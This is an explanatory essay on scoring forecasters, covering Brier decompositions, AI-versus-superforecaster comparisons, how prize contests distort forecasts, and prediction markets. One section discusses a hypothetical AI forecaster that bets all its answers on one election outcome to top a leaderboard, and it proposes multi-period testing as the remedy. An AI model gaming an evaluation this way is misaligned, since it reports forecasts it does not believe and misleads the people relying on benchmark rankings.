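Suppose Clara answers only questions where the chance of a yes is 2%, and always forecasts 2%. David answers questions where the chance is 40%. After a lot of research, he works out that half of his questions really have a 10% chance and the other half 70%. His expected score improves from 0.24 to 0.15, the average of 0.09 and 0.21. Although he has discovered something nobody else knew and Clara has discovered nothing, his average score is still nearly eight times hers.

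A raw average of Brier scores favours safe questions, so forecasters whose averages are public have a reason to avoid questions with uncertain answers. In *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues observe that scoring rules use only the reported forecasts and ignore which questions a person chose. They investigated whether good and bad forecasters choose different questions, which would make their choices evidence of ability.

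Some scores also ignore when a forecaster was right. Tournaments that let people revise their forecasts often average the error over all the days a question was open, and Murmann and Beisemann criticize this practice for that reason. Suppose one person forecasts 90% for the first half of the period and 50% for the second, another does the reverse, and the answer turns out to be yes. Both have an average squared error of 0.13, though the first gave the event a high probability much earlier. That early forecast is more useful to anyone who has to prepare for a new AI capability.

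### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A Brier average mixes several things, and one can separate them:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To do this, one groups the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between that share and q, the share of all events that happened, averaged in the same way. It is large when events given different probabilities happen at very different rates. Uncertainty is q(1 − q), which depends only on the questions, so the forecaster can't change it.

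The table applies this to Anna, who gave all twenty AI milestones a 50% chance, and Ben, who gave 80% to the ten that were reached and 20% to the rest. It also includes two imaginary sports markets from Decker's *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (2026). One gives every team a 50% chance of winning, which is perfectly calibrated in a sport without draws because every game has one winner and one loser. The other gives each team a chance of either 100% or 0% and is wrong in 1% of games.

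| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Market giving every team 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Market that is always certain | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The first market is better calibrated than the second but gives a fan no information about who will win. Decker was reacting to a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, had welcomed its finding that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, and added, "Can't beat that." The sports example shows that a market can be well calibrated and still leave room for a more informative one. But Decker did not conclude that real markets are uninformative. When he compared their Brier scores with those of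 other forecasts, the markets consistently beat everything except sports betting, which is itself a market.

Calibration without discrimination can still be useful. *Every Day You See One More Card* (Recht, 2026) describes how the astronomer Edmond Halley used a table of ages to put the odds that a 25-year-old would reach 26 at about 80 to 1. Those odds are the same for every 25-year-old, so they don't help anyone guess who will die. They were still what a seller of annuities needed, because the seller's profit depended on the total across all buyers. Recht argues more broadly that the method of grading largely determines the forecast. If a forecaster treats past and future events as interchangeable and expects to be graded on the average, the best she can do is report the past rate. For many questions about AI, it isn't clear which past events should count as interchangeable with the next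 one.

According to Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the decomposition suits people who repeatedly forecast the same kind of event, such as rain. It does not readily carry over to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons or let people update their forecasts. In a small tournament, a forecaster might also give a different probability to each of a dozen questions. Each group of equal forecasts then contains only one event, which either happened or didn't, so the formula gives her perfect discrimination and attributes her entire Brier score to bad calibration, whatever probabilities she gave.

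### Making different records comparable

One remedy for the problem of question choice is to subtract the forecaster's score from that of a reference forecast, but the choice of reference can reverse the ranking. If the reference is the usual rate for each question, David gains 0.09 and Clara gains nothing, because her forecast was the same 2%. If the reference is always 50%, Clara gains 0.23 and David only 0.10.

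A score can also compare forecasters with one another, as Metaculus's peer score does. An easy question then brings little credit, since everyone does well on it. People can still choose questions where they expect to know more than the rest, but that is mostly good because it leads them to questions where they can add information. But the score also depends on who else took part, so the same forecasts score higher against beginners than against professionals.

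A third method estimates how hard each question was and adjusts for it. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes how ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's running test of AI forecasters, does this. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own forecast. For the rest, a statistical model uses everyone's scores to estimate one number for each forecaster's ability and one for each question's difficulty. The model can compare two forecasters who answered different questions if other forecasters answered some from both sets, though each such link adds some error.

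Such adjustments keep a scoring rule proper, because a forecaster can't improve the correction by misreporting. They also seem to make rankings more accurate. The institute tested several methods on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports how closely each method's ranking matched the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. Raw Brier scores reached 0.64, a comparison with a reference forecast 0.78, the peer score 0.81 and the difficulty adjustment 0.91. Real forecasters may be less orderly than simulated ones.

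The most direct way to compare forecasters fairly is to give them all the same questions, as tournaments do. But the organisers still choose the questions, and scores on a set full of sports results may be a poor guide to how well someone forecasts wars or new technology. Forecasts also have to be made before the answers are known. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports an AI system whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench questions from 2024. Those questions had already resolved, so the system's searches might have turned up traces of the answers.

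### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

Every two weeks, ForecastBench gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen in a year. The other half, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from markets and forecasting platforms. *ForecastBench* (2024) reported the first results, in which language models did worse than superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

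The human score comes from a single round. According to Dominus, 39 superforecasters took part in July 2024. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions, so Bastani and colleagues call the comparison "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

In early July 2026 the blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* set off a public argument. Two weeks later, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi AI's system the p-value was 0.41, which means that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. A high p-value doesn't show that the two are equally accurate, and the xAI and DeepMind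 systems, with p-values around 0.15, had weaker claims to parity. The institute warned that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time. It also announced that, for the first time, a named AI system had ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often call for judgment about one-off events.

The reply came from Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, owns the trademark "Superforecaster" and is building its own AI forecasting tools. Its objections still deserve an answer on their merits. *Not So Fast* argues that the institute compared constantly improving machines with a "frozen" snapshot of people who had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems merely repeat market prices. ForecastBench shows its tournament entrants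 the price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus's analysis helps test these objections. Because the difficulty of a market question is the market's Brier score, the adjusted score measures how much a forecaster improved on the price. The superforecasters had a raw score of 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions, compared with the market's 0.100, an improvement of 0.017. Cassi AI's system improved on the market by 0.022 on its own questions. On the Brier Index in August 2026, that put the system at 76.6 and the superforecasters at 75.6. Copying the price in the prompt would have scored 70.9, and copying the more recent price from the day the forecast was due would have scored 72.3. Copying alone therefore doesn't explain the system's place, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices.

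Luck remains a possible explanation. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent who predicted that, with enough evaluations, some AI would eventually pass the human mark by chance. Dominus tested 527 entries against the price they were shown and found 442 significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, no entry, including the superforecasters', was significantly better.

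The different questions seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Forecasters generally gain more on the market when the price is close to 50%, so the mix of questions could have favoured either side. But when Dominus reweighted the human questions to match the full pool, the superforecasters' score improved by only 0.0006. The published index is more misleading, because it includes the average difficulty of all the resolved market questions. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* cited the superforecasters' lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8. By August the average difficulty had risen by more than a third, and the superforecasters' figure had fallen to 75.6 although their forecasts had not changed.

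The remaining objection is about how the humans worked. The institute's evidence supports AI parity with superforecasters who each answered once, in 2024, and mostly on their own. It provides little evidence about how AI compares with a team that discusses and revises its forecasts for weeks, which is what Good Judgment's clients pay for. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch calls for a contest with the same questions, starting time, information and scoring rules for both sides, and writes that no AI company has accepted Good Judgment's invitation.

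Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for what happened, so a gap of 0.26 is like giving the right answer 50% instead of 49.87%. The p-value was 0.935, so the result was a statistical tie. It also implies a margin of error of roughly six points in either direction, so one team could still be somewhat better.

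The trend is clearer than the summer result. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points, which is like giving the right answer a 41% probability when the professionals gave it 50%. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cited Metaculus's reports that its professionals led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which is no longer true. The gap also depends on which bots are counted. A team of all 274 trailed by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

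Hatch answers that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, who work in teams under a particular method. That is true, but it makes the claim of human superiority much narrower than it was a year earlier. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he too has an interest. Alexander goes further and says that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. He is unsure how far this extends to other kinds of questions, such as what would happen if a particular party won an election.

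The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Before it took place, Good Judgment said that another round with the same design would only "reset the clock" on the flaw.

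## How competing for a prize distorts forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. But most forecasting contests rank their entrants and give prizes only to those at the top. A good score wins nothing if too many others beat it, so an entrant may have a better chance of a prize if she reports a forecast she doesn't believe.

Suppose 21 people enter a contest with one question, and all of them think the event has a 10% chance. If they all report 10%, they tie and a random draw decides the winner. Someone who lowers her forecast to 9% beats the other 20 if the event doesn't happen, which has a 90% chance. The others can undercut her, until everyone reports 0% and they are tied again. Then one person who reports a higher number wins if the event happens, and that 10% chance is more than twice the 1 in 21 chance of winning the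 draw.

| Reports | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| All 21 say 10% | 4.8% each |
| One says 9%, twenty say 10% | 90% for the one |
| All 21 say 0% | 4.8% each |
| One says 100%, twenty say 0% | 10% for the one |
| Two say 100%, nineteen say 0% | 5% for each of the two, 4.7% for each of the nineteen |

In the last row, nobody can gain by switching alone. An entrant who moved from 0% to 100% would share a 10% chance with two others, and one who moved from 100% to 0% would share a 90% chance with nineteen. So 21 people who agree that the chance is 10% all report either 0% or 100%. None of these forecasts is honest, though their average of 9.5% is still informative.

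*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes Lichtendahl and Winkler's 2007 model of a contest between two forecasters, each of whom cares partly about her score and partly about a bonus for beating the other. When rank matters, the two typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. In the paper's simple example, one forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance and her rival reports 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 91% instead would let her win if it does, which she thinks has an 80% chance.

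Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, to predict the US college basketball tournament. He built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five, which carried prizes. Witkowski and colleagues point out that the organiser of such a contest gets distorted forecasts, and that entrants put effort into predicting each other that could have gone into the question.

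### Gambling from behind, hedging from ahead

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that these tricks can still help an entrant win when there are many questions, contrary to a common belief among people who run contests. In their counterexample, one entrant knows the true probability of every event, while the others know nothing and answer 50% on every question. The expert improves her chance of winning by hedging, or moving her forecasts towards 50%.

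Suppose an expert is 90% sure of every answer, and a rival says 50% each time, for a squared error of 0.25 per question. If the expert reports 90%, her error is 0.01 when she is right and 0.81 when she is wrong, so she falls behind the rival if she is wrong on more than 30% of the questions. If she reports 70%, her errors are 0.09 and 0.49, and she falls behind only if she is wrong on more than 40%. Hedging therefore worsens her expected score but makes her less likely to fall behind.

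This holds for any large number of questions, but the gain can be tiny. With 32 questions, the honest expert would lose about one contest in 1,200 and the hedging expert about one in 180,000. Few people would shift every forecast by 20 points for so small a gain. Still, the proof shows that having many questions doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy.

More reassuringly, Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will both report roughly what they believe if each is unsure what the other will report and thinks her own chance of winning is between about 20% and 80%. The proof assumes that the events are independent. The condition on winning chances is also harder to meet as questions are added, because even a slightly better forecaster becomes increasingly likely to win. Monroe and colleagues expect exaggeration to return when there are more contestants, because each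 good forecaster then has to beat the best of the others.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes both caution and gambling in the football forecasting contests of a university mathematics department. MacKay was leading the 2010 World Cup contest with a few games left, and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. After 2014 the department used the logarithmic score, which gives minus infinity to anyone who assigned zero probability to the actual result. Some players still put all their probability on one result towards the end, and finished with that score.

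MacKay's remedy is to collect all forecasts before the first event, so that nobody knows whether they are ahead. That would reduce accuracy on questions about AI, where a forecast made in January may be badly out of date by June. Monroe and colleagues suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, so that they could keep updating their forecasts.

### Honest contests can pick the wrong winner

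Even if everyone is honest, the best forecaster may have little chance of winning. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions. The best entrant's forecasts matched the true probabilities, the worst entrant's were off by 30 percentage points, and the rest were spread evenly in between. Errors were randomly too high or too low. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best entrants never won.

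If every event has a true chance of 50%, a perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random can expect a total of 26, but luck typically moves it by about 1 in either direction, so she beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With a few hundred such people in the contest, Aldous expects a winning total of around 23. The best forecasters all give nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same total, while the less accurate ones differ from one another and so have many more chances at a low total.

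The paradox depends on some entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 15 points, the better forecasters won more often, though less reliably than one might expect. The simulation also assumed that entrants' errors are unrelated, which Aldous considers its more serious weakness, since entrants who read the same evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction.

### Paying by lottery

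Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has only a limited number of possible results, while an entrant can choose from infinitely many forecasts, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. Their solution is to add chance. In their event lottery for a single question:

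1. Each entrant gets a score of 1 minus her squared error.
2. The organiser subtracts the average score of the other entrants from hers.
3. With n entrants, her chance of the prize is 1/n plus 1/n times that difference.
4. A random draw with these chances picks the winner.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 50%, and Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. In an ordinary contest, Alice's honest forecast cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If she says 100% instead, she wins half the time. In the event lottery, her chance of winning rises linearly with her score, so the forecast with the best expected score also gives her the best chance of the prize. Her honest forecast gives her a 38.7% chance whatever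 happens. Saying 100% would give her 47% if the event happens and 13.7% if it doesn't, an average of 30.3%.

With several questions, the organiser can average each entrant's chances of winning across the questions and hold one draw. This gives everyone a reason to forecast honestly even if the events are related, but with n entrants nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants would win at most 2% of the time. The organiser can instead hold a draw for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most draws. With enough questions the best forecaster will almost certainly win, but the proof requires the events to be independent.

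Frongillo and colleagues analysed a scheme that needs fewer questions. The organiser adds up each entrant's scores, multiplies the total by a small number η, and makes that entrant's chance of winning proportional to e raised to the result. If η is below 1/4, no entrant has a reason to report a forecast more than 4η away from her belief.

To keep forecasts within 4 percentage points of entrants' beliefs, η has to be 0.01. Suppose one entrant's average squared error is 0.1 lower than another's, which is a very large gap. After 100 questions, her total score is 10 points higher, but she is only 1.1 times as likely to win as the other entrant. After 10,000 questions, she is about 22,000 times as likely to win. Frongillo and colleagues also assume that events are independent.

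Their formulas can require many questions to guarantee an accurate winner. Suppose an organiser with 100 entrants wants to be 95% sure that the winner's average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. About 1,500 questions would be enough in an ordinary contest if everyone were honest, compared with about 166,000 under the scheme with η and 444,000 with a draw for each question. These are cautious upper limits, and a real contest might need far fewer, but the AI survey described earlier had only eleven questions.

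### Scoring against the best peers

According to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, neither lottery scheme had, as far as they knew, ever been used in a meaningful competition. One important reason is that organisers don't want chance to pick the winner. Their alternative, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", involves no draw. To score one entrant on one question, the organiser:

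1. sets aside that entrant's forecasts and that question;
2. ranks the other entrants by their squared errors on the remaining questions;
3. averages the forecasts that the top few percent of them gave on the question set aside;
4. scores the entrant by her squared distance from that average.

The organiser repeats this for every entrant and question, and the lowest total wins. Suppose an event had a true chance of 5% but happened. A forecaster who said 6% would have a squared error of 0.88 in an ordinary contest. Under WOMAC, her error would be 0.0004 if her best peers' forecasts averaged 4%. The method removes much of the luck that makes gambling attractive.

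Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two past contests, one with 1,683 people who had answered all 50 questions and one with 304 people and 58 questions. They scored everyone on a random subset of questions and checked how well the scores predicted squared errors on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted them substantially better than ordinary scores did, which is good evidence that WOMAC needs fewer questions to find skilled forecasters. But the entrants had made their forecasts under other rules, so the test couldn't show how people would behave if WOMAC decided the prize.

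Srinivasan and colleagues proved that forecasting honestly can be an entrant's best strategy when the others are honest, if the organiser scores everyone against the true probabilities and people's errors meet certain assumptions. They have no such proof for WOMAC, which only estimates those probabilities.

One worry is that entrants would try to guess what the leading forecasters will say. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that real outcomes determine who counts as a leading forecaster, so guessing the leaders' views should be about the same as guessing the truth. That is persuasive when the leaders know as much as anyone. But an entrant who has good reason to say 95% when the leaders say 60% would score worse for it, even if the event happened. This could be a serious drawback for questions about AI, where a small group may know something the rest of the field has missed.

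### Betting a benchmark on one election

AI forecasters can win in the same way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system in September 2024 that has to forecast political and economic events in 2025. Many of these events depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest system would estimate each event's probability under each possible president, then average the two, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning. A system that only needs to top the leaderboard should pick one candidate and make every other forecast as if that candidate had won. If the two candidates have nearly equal chances, this strategy has about a 50% chance of producing an excellent score.

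In their example, a hidden fair coin decides whether a series of visible coins will land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always says two-thirds, another always says one-third, and an honest one says one-half. The table gives the expected logarithmic score for each visible coin, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Coins favour heads | Coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
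| Always two-thirds | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Always one-third | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Honest 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average, but in each column one of the two gamblers is ahead of her. The more coins there are, the less likely she is to come first by luck. With enough coins, she will almost never come first, and each gambler will win about half the time.

Competing for a prize can distort forecasts even if nobody intends it. If developers test many systems with different biases, the top scorer is likely to be one whose bias happened to suit that year. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet consistently on one outcome, since their forecasts on related questions are often inconsistent. But people do something similar. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring the answers to maximise the chance of winning,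 and to considering how many competitors would make similar predictions.

As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues propose testing systems over several separate periods, each starting on a different date, so that a single event such as an election matters in only one of them. This should eventually expose a system that gambles.

### When the hidden coin is the pace of AI progress

Many questions about AI could depend on the overall pace of progress, because one better training method can change many answers at once. An entrant who is unsure whether progress will be fast or slow in a given year can improve her chance of winning by picking one and answering every question to match.

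Answers to different questions about AI progress do not always move together. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, only some results came in well above the median forecast, so someone who had bet on fast progress on every question would have done well on some and badly on others.

Even a weak correlation between questions matters a great deal, though. If the results of n questions all have a correlation of ρ with one another, a standard statistical formula shows that their average is as noisy as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, 350 questions are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest design can reliably identify the best forecaster in the extreme case where every event is a copy of the first.

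WOMAC also has trouble when questions are related. If AI progress in some year is faster than most people expected, the entrants who did best on the other questions will include many who predicted fast progress. WOMAC then scores everyone else against their average. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that questions are independent and suggest treating each cluster of related questions separately, but all the questions in a contest about AI may belong to one cluster.

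After a year of fast progress, the top of an AI forecasting leaderboard will probably contain many people who expected it, and after a slow year it will probably contain many sceptics. Some of them will have understood the technology better than others, and some will have made one lucky guess about the overall pace that helped them on forty questions. Testing forecasters over several periods helps less than it does with elections, because a fast trend in AI can last for years, and the same guess can keep scoring well. More useful evidence of skill would come from questions that divide people who agree about the overall pace, such as which benchmarks will improve most.

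### How far to trust a winner

The winning margin matters more than the rank for judging who is the better forecaster. MacKay calculates that if two people's forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points over 100 independent questions, their average squared errors should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is more skilled. MacKay won the 2010 contest by 0.002 and attributes the win to luck. Over 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities are always 10 points off has about a 16% chance of beating one whose probabilities are exactly right. Over 400 questions, the chance is about 2%.

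*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports a similar calculation for AI systems that try to beat market prices. A system whose forecasts typically differ from the price by 15 points needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of showing a true advantage of 0.02 in average squared error, and about 1,400 to show an advantage of 0.01. On the same assumptions, showing the superforecasters' advantage of 0.017 over the market on ForecastBench would take about 480 questions, but that advantage was measured on 57. These figures assume independent questions, so a contest only about AI would need more, because its questions are likely to be related.

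The way a contest pays also affects how far its leaderboard can be trusted. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Metaculus tournaments, which paid only the top few places, gave forecasters an incentive to distort their probabilities and withhold information. They also found that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was not proper. An organiser can avoid the distortion by paying everyone in proportion to a proper score. But Witkowski and colleagues note that one large prize attracts more attention and is cheaper to administer than many small ones. Srinivasan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that organisers still strongly preferred to rank people by total score.

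The title of superforecaster began as a prize in the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament on world events. The top 2% of forecasters received it, along with a paid trip to a conference, so anyone close to the cutoff had a reason to gamble. Aldous quotes a 2015 study that found superforecasters' results did not fall back towards the average the next year, as they should have if most had won the title through luck or gambling. They remained highly accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions on many topics.

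## Prediction markets and private bets

Anyone who finds a wrong price in a prediction market can make money from it, even if someone else forecasts better, whereas a contest rewards only the people at the top of its ranking.

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, explains how an ordinary bet can be turned into a prediction market. Two people who disagree about whether it will rain on Monday can each give $5 to a third person, who hands the $10 to the winner. A bank can do this for strangers by selling a pair of coupons for $10, one that pays $10 if it rains and one that pays $10 if it doesn't. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one coupon will pay. Buyers keep the coupon they prefer and sell the other. If rain coupons sell for $3.20, the market's estimate is a 32% chance of rain.

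A contract on AI works the same way. Suppose an exchange lists one that pays $1 if a company releases a new model by the end of March, and publishes the resolution criteria. One trader buys "yes" for 30 cents, another buys "no" for 70 cents, and the exchange holds the dollar. Either trader can sell to someone else before the deadline. The exchange then applies the criteria and pays the dollar to whoever holds the winning side.

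If a trader believes the chance of a release is q and buys "yes" at price c, she gains 1 − c with probability q and loses c with probability 1 − q. Her expected gain is

q(1 − c) − (1 − q)c = q − c

Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if a prediction about AI comes true. A trader who thinks the probability is 45% expects to gain 15 cents per contract by buying "yes". If she thinks it is 20%, she should buy "no" for 70 cents, and expects to gain 10 cents. Her buying uses up the cheapest offers, so the price moves towards her belief. If she agrees with the price, she expects to gain nothing, however good her reasons are, because the market rewards traders for correcting the price.

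Traders decide how much to stake, so confident or rich traders move the price more than others. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), which is about the large real-money market Polymarket, notes that a price equals the traders' average belief only under certain conditions on their budgets and preferences. Most of this section's evidence on prices comes from Polymarket or Kalshi.

### The case for betting on disputes

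Hanson, an economist, complained that universities reward researchers for telling a good story rather than for being right. His example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, decades before geologists accepted it. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds that implied at least a 20% chance that he would be proved right. Instead of ignoring him, his opponents would have had to accept that figure or bet enough money to lower it.

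Hanson also thought that markets could pay for research. In one of his invented stories, a foundation subsidises a market on the mass of the neutrino, and the market price implies a 4% chance that the mass is high. A laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and learns that the chance is at most 0.1%. It bets against a high mass, publishes its result, and sells at a profit of $400,000 once others are convinced. The foundation does not have to choose a researcher or a method. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) describes a simpler version that economists in Stockholm later tried, with a market on which psychology findings would fail when other researchers repeated the experiments.

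In a 2012 post, *A Bet Is a Tax on Bullshit*, Tabarrok defended the election forecaster Nate Silver for offering a bet to a television host who had dismissed his forecast. He argued that a bet costs more for people who don't believe what they are saying. Suppose two commentators both claim that a milestone has a 90% chance, and someone offers them a "yes" contract that pays $1 for 80 cents. The one who believes the claim expects to gain 10 cents per contract, while the other, who privately believes the chance is 50%, expects to lose 30 cents.

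A bet does little to discourage exaggeration, though, when the stake is small compared with the value of the attention a bold claim gets. The weather forecaster Piers Corbyn, Hanson's own example of a scientific bettor, bet against a bookmaker to get publicity, and the bookmaker took the bets for the same reason. A refusal to bet is also weak evidence of insincerity, since some people dislike risk or don't trust the other side to pay. Hanson replies that anyone with strong opinions can surely risk $10 a year. Bets that small would build a track record but would hardly deter anyone from exaggerating.

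### Which claims about AI markets discourage

Many of the most important claims about AI concern events years away, and a trader who bets on them has to leave her money on the exchange until the bet is settled. At 4% interest, a contract that is certain to pay $1 in five years is worth about 82 cents today (1 ÷ 1.04⁵). Unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds, large pricing errors can persist because traders gain too little by correcting them.

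Suppose a milestone has a 5% chance of happening within five years and "yes" trades at 15 cents. A trader who knows the true chance can buy "no" for 85 cents and expect 95 cents back, but that is only about 2.2% a year, so she would do better to leave her money in the bank. The table shows the range of prices at which traders who must hold the contract to the end would gain nothing by correcting the price. It ignores fees and risk aversion, which would widen the ranges.

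| Time to payout | True chance 5% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 48 to 52 cents |
| 5 years | 4.1 to 22 cents | 41 to 59 cents |
| 10 years | 3.4 to 36 cents | 34 to 66 cents |

A price of 20 cents on an unlikely AI milestone in the 2030s may therefore be very weak evidence of the milestone's probability. The ranges for unlikely events extend mostly upwards, so such prices are more likely to be too high than too low.

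Hanson foresaw this problem and proposed holding the stakes in shares or other assets that earn a return. He also pointed out that people buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them at any time. Being able to sell early helps a trader only if the price moves towards the truth before they want to sell. On slow questions little news arrives each year, and Hanson worried that someone could keep a price wrong and wait for better-informed traders to give up.

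A second group of claims attracts too few traders. On Polymarket, the top 1% of events account for 64% of the money traded, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which covers about 764,000 events. Kalshi's contract on an AI gold medal at the Olympiad drew about $88,000, although this was one of the best-known milestones in the field. A more obscure question, such as how reliably AI agents handle invoices, would probably attract far less.

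Apart from any subsidy, one trader's gain is another's loss, so skilled traders need others to win money from. Marginal Revolution's *Five open questions about prediction markets* (2006) doubted that enough uninformed people would take part, because they can gamble for fun in Las Vegas or build savings by buying shares. Contracts on politicians and Michael Jackson were popular, but few people bet on dull questions for entertainment. Hanson proposes that a sponsor subsidise the market by funding an automatic market-maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices based on what it already holds. The program loses money only to traders who move the price towards the final answer. A company or foundation that wants to know something specific about AI could pay for this, but the sponsor's interest would then determine what the market covers, rather than the importance of the claim.

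Some contracts can't reward traders for being right. If a contract pays $1 when AI has killed everyone, nobody will be there to collect, so "yes" is worthless and its price should be close to zero even if every trader thinks extinction is likely. Hanson saw the same problem with bets on nuclear war. He also noted that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone "too rich to care about money", even if they believed it. Forecasters have tried substitutes for both kinds of outcome, but these have their own problems.

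### Does money make forecasts more accurate?

Economists commonly assume that people forecast better when they can lose money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, tested this on 208 American football games. They compared prices on TradeSports, where people bet real money, with prices on NewsFutures, where people bet play money and the richest players could bid for a few prizes. They used the last price before noon on game day.

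| Measure | Real money | Play money |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between price and outcome | 0.439 | 0.436 |
| Average squared error | 0.219 | 0.218 |
| Rank in a contest with 1,947 people after 14 weeks | 12th | 11th |

The differences in accuracy were far too small to be statistically significant. Always answering 50% would have given a squared error of 0.25, so neither market predicted individual games very accurately, though both did better than nearly everyone in the contest.

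Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result, but one of his co-authors worked at a university and another at Yahoo. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explain the tie between real-money and play-money markets by two opposing effects. Real money gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but some traders may have a lot of it only because of inheritance or luck. In a play-money market, the only way to become rich is to forecast well, so the players with the most influence tend to be the best forecasters. They also warn that football is an easy case, because newspapers and bookmakers had already done most of the research. On an obscure question about AI, somebody has to do that research first, and play money may not be enough to motivate them.

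Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, reports that his later play-money market, Hypermind, was on average 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, both real-money markets, on Brexit, Trump's nomination and election, and Macron's election. The comparison covers only these four events, which he chose because they were surprising. A market that was just less sure of the favourites would have scored well on most of them.

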